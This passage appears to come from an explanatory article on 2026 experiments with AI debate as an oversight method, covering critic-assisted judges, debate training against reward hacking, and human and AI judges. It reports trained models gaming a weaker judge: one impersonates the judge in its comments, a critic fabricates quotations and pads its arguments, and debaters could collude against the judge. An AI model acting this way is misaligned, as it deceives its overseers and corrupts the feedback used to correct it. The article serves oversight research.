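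Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict on code, it had done some of its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For the judges that benefited from debate, the figure was at least 78% with or without a critic.

Even the successful judges may not have been checking the critic's arguments very well. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference, but the researchers suspect that the judges often just accepted the critic's verdict.

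The gains also depend on how weak the judge is. For the larger Qwen pair on code, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, and replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut it to 3.3. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Scores after debate hardly changed, while scores after consultancy rose. A critic therefore seems to make up for a judge's weakness when the judge needs the criticism and is good enough to use it.

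This experiment tests only part of the original proposal. The critic could agree with the solution, so it was not a true opponent, and a commenter on the post called the method "a scaffolded grader". Further rounds of argument also made little difference for the pairs that benefited on code and puzzles, as the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it read the rebuttals. In theory, debate helps a judge largely by narrowing the dispute over many rounds, but a judge who can read the whole solution may not need the dispute narrowed.

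### Training a model through debate

During training, a model adapts to the judge over many attempts and can learn the judge's weaknesses, which it has no chance to do in a single debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind experiment testing whether debate still helps when the model adapts in this way. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) resembles RLHF, except that a model does the rating.

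The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for being right.

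| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The two-point gain is small, and the team did only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with the right answers. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

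After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell in the baseline run, which had no critic, even though her reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept her accuracy near its peak. This difference matters more in practice than the peak itself because developers who don't have the right answers can see only the reward, so they would not know when to stop the baseline run.

Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in which she pretended to be the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these tricks when Bob criticised her, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

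Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because long arguments swayed the judge too easily. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but Bob still quibbled over the wording of problems and sometimes wrote in capital letters. In some runs the team instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on defeating Alice, and he ended up behaving just as he did when instructed to attack.

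The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to Bob helped this judge considerably, and Alice became almost as accurate as she was with the normal judge and no reply. Adding a reply did not help the normal judge.

In a blog post with the same title, the team argues that Bob's dishonesty is acceptable in itself. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to attack it as hard as possible, whether or not it is correct. This is reasonable if false attacks only force Alice to write clearer solutions. But the method also needs a word limit, which is less reassuring because 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

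Another test suggests that the truth can be hard to argue for. The team used the right answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could often tell who was right but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or hard to change.

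When the team trained the baseline on a fifth of the problems, what Alice learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what she learned from the right answers. The team thinks judge hacking spreads more easily because a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

All of this assumes that both players try to win. If Alice and Bob already shared a hidden aim, they could cooperate to fool the judge. In one test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training soon taught her to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Overriding an instruction is a mild test, though, and the team has not yet tried debate on a model that has learned to deceive.

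### Whether the critic has to learn

A concurrent experiment, which the DeepMind team compares with its own, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind team thinks the problems were too easy. The model could solve most of them before training, and the judge could already recognise most correct solutions.

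A model can improve while its judge gets worse, because reinforcement learning typically favours the attempts that earn more reward than others. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much on average as a wrong one.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model. For each of 28 questions, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls per question. A weaker model scored the results, and the researchers selected the solutions it scored highest, since training would gradually favour those.

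If the judge gives a correct solution a score of 0.7 and a wrong but confident one 0.9, selecting the higher-scored one picks the wrong solution. If critiques lower the scores to 0.6 and 0.3, it picks the correct one. Something similar happened on programming problems, where stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate unless there was a critic. Letting the first model reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles, but reduced it on proofs in Lean.

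Selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. This matters because the original proposal relies on two players improving against each other, and a fixed critic would be much simpler to manage. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, however, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, so the team considers it essential to train Bob alongside Alice.

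Both findings could be correct. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the critic than a long training run, in which a model can discover a trick that works on every question. The Arcadia researchers suggest that a stronger critic may help only once the other side has learned to exploit a fixed critic. Their sample of questions was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

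### People and weaker models as judges

The judges in these training experiments were language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people in five experiments, and more than 75,000 from models.

The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

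About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s was only about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. This design let the researchers see how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
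|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, and consultancy produced no increase. But the people in the debate experiment started out doing worse than guessing. The percentages suggest there were about 90 of them, and with so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

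People who were more confident were more often right. Of those who had read a debate on the same point, including those in the group experiments, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74.0% of those among them who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The two kinds of vote, which the researchers calculated from judgements they had already collected, also improved accuracy, but discussing the debate with other people did not. In the experiment with human groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

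Debate helped few of the AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. The stronger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so debate gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the early results with hidden texts.

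Some AI judges also had instructions to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 hold either kind of belief more firmly. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they change their minds, because the same instructions also told the judges to reconsider if the debate gave them good reasons.

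Groups of AI judges had trouble too. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge who was right gave in during discussion 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered judge who was wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and switched to it 25.8% of the time. Expanding the panels from three to seven judges did not reliably improve any of the methods.

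### Trusting the system being checked

The people in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment had no reason to trust one debater more than the other. In practice, a judge may know which answer the AI system prefers and that the system is usually right. This knowledge makes the judge more prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this problem using simpler methods than full debate. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. The participants read GPT-4's answer to each question and then did research online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. The suggestions did not help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in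 GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment with 192 people came closer to debate. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could talk to it answered 69% correctly. Others could also read one argument for each of the two possible answers. They answered 73% correctly, which is not reliably different from the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers. However, the experiment allowed no rebuttals, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026.

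Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and co-authors found that people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, this may not have required any skill at checking the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions with four options each, and guesses the rest. That person will get about 55% right. Suppose the model gets 60% right, including 60% of the ones the person doesn't know. If the person answers what they know and copies the model otherwise, they will get

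$$0.40+0.60\times0.60=76\%$$

right, which beats both. But they will not have caught a single mistake on any question they couldn't already answer. The records of the conversations fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, so longer questioning did not go with better results, though people may also have asked more about the harder questions.

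This strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because people know the answers to fewer of the questions they need help with. A good test of debate should therefore compare it both with consultancy and with simply deferring to the AI. It should also look separately at the questions the AI gets wrong.

### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers. Researchers need the answers to tell whether a debate led the judge to the truth or was only persuasive. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, the reward alone would have made the baseline look like a success. The Arcadia researchers add that if debate training doesn't work on tasks with known answers, it almost certainly won't work on others. That is a good reason to start with such tasks, but success on them doesn't show that debate will work on others.

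The tests used to score judges are a specification, and they can be wrong in the same ways as other specifications. In early experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this result mainly to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine, so a judge who correctly approved a program that returned ten was marked wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

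The final answer may also be the wrong thing to check. In a trial debate on a mathematics problem, the critic accepted an unproved claim on which the whole solution depended. The final number matched the answer key, so the solution counted as right. This may not matter in a competition, but much of what people want from research is the reasoning. In the tutoring study, an estimate of the effect on exam marks is of little use without good reason to think the comparison was fair.

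Research would also test the parts of debate that these experiments hardly used. A judge can settle a dispute about a program by trying one input, as in the tree example, but a debater might need several rounds and more than 150 words to show that the parents of tutored pupils also gave them more help at home. Most of the experiments used a form of free-form debate, in which the debaters argue as they like within a limit on length. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. The experiments described here did not test the protocols with proved guarantees, so they provide little evidence about whether real models can break a large question into small ones honestly.

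Advice has a further difficulty, because the best recommendation depends on who is asking. Bob often quibbled over the wording of mathematics problems, but this usually failed to persuade the judge, who could work through the problem and see that the quibble made no difference. When someone asks for advice about changing jobs, however, a critic can always mention something the answer left out, and the judge may be unable to tell which omissions matter to that person.

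On questions about values, researchers can't say in advance which debater should win. Carro and co-authors studied debates on subjective questions in 2025 and found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. This favours the truth when the models' beliefs are accurate, but it favours the wrong answer when a model is mistaken. The same effect may have helped the honest side in experiments that assigned one debater a false answer, since that debater often had to argue against its own beliefs.

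The DeepMind team suggests testing debate on such tasks by using a more powerful model in place of the answer key, while smaller models debate and judge. This would show whether training had moved the smaller judge away from the stronger model's verdicts, but not whether those verdicts were right. The stronger model's verdict would be only another opinion on whether an improvement in exam marks is worth the cost of the tutoring.
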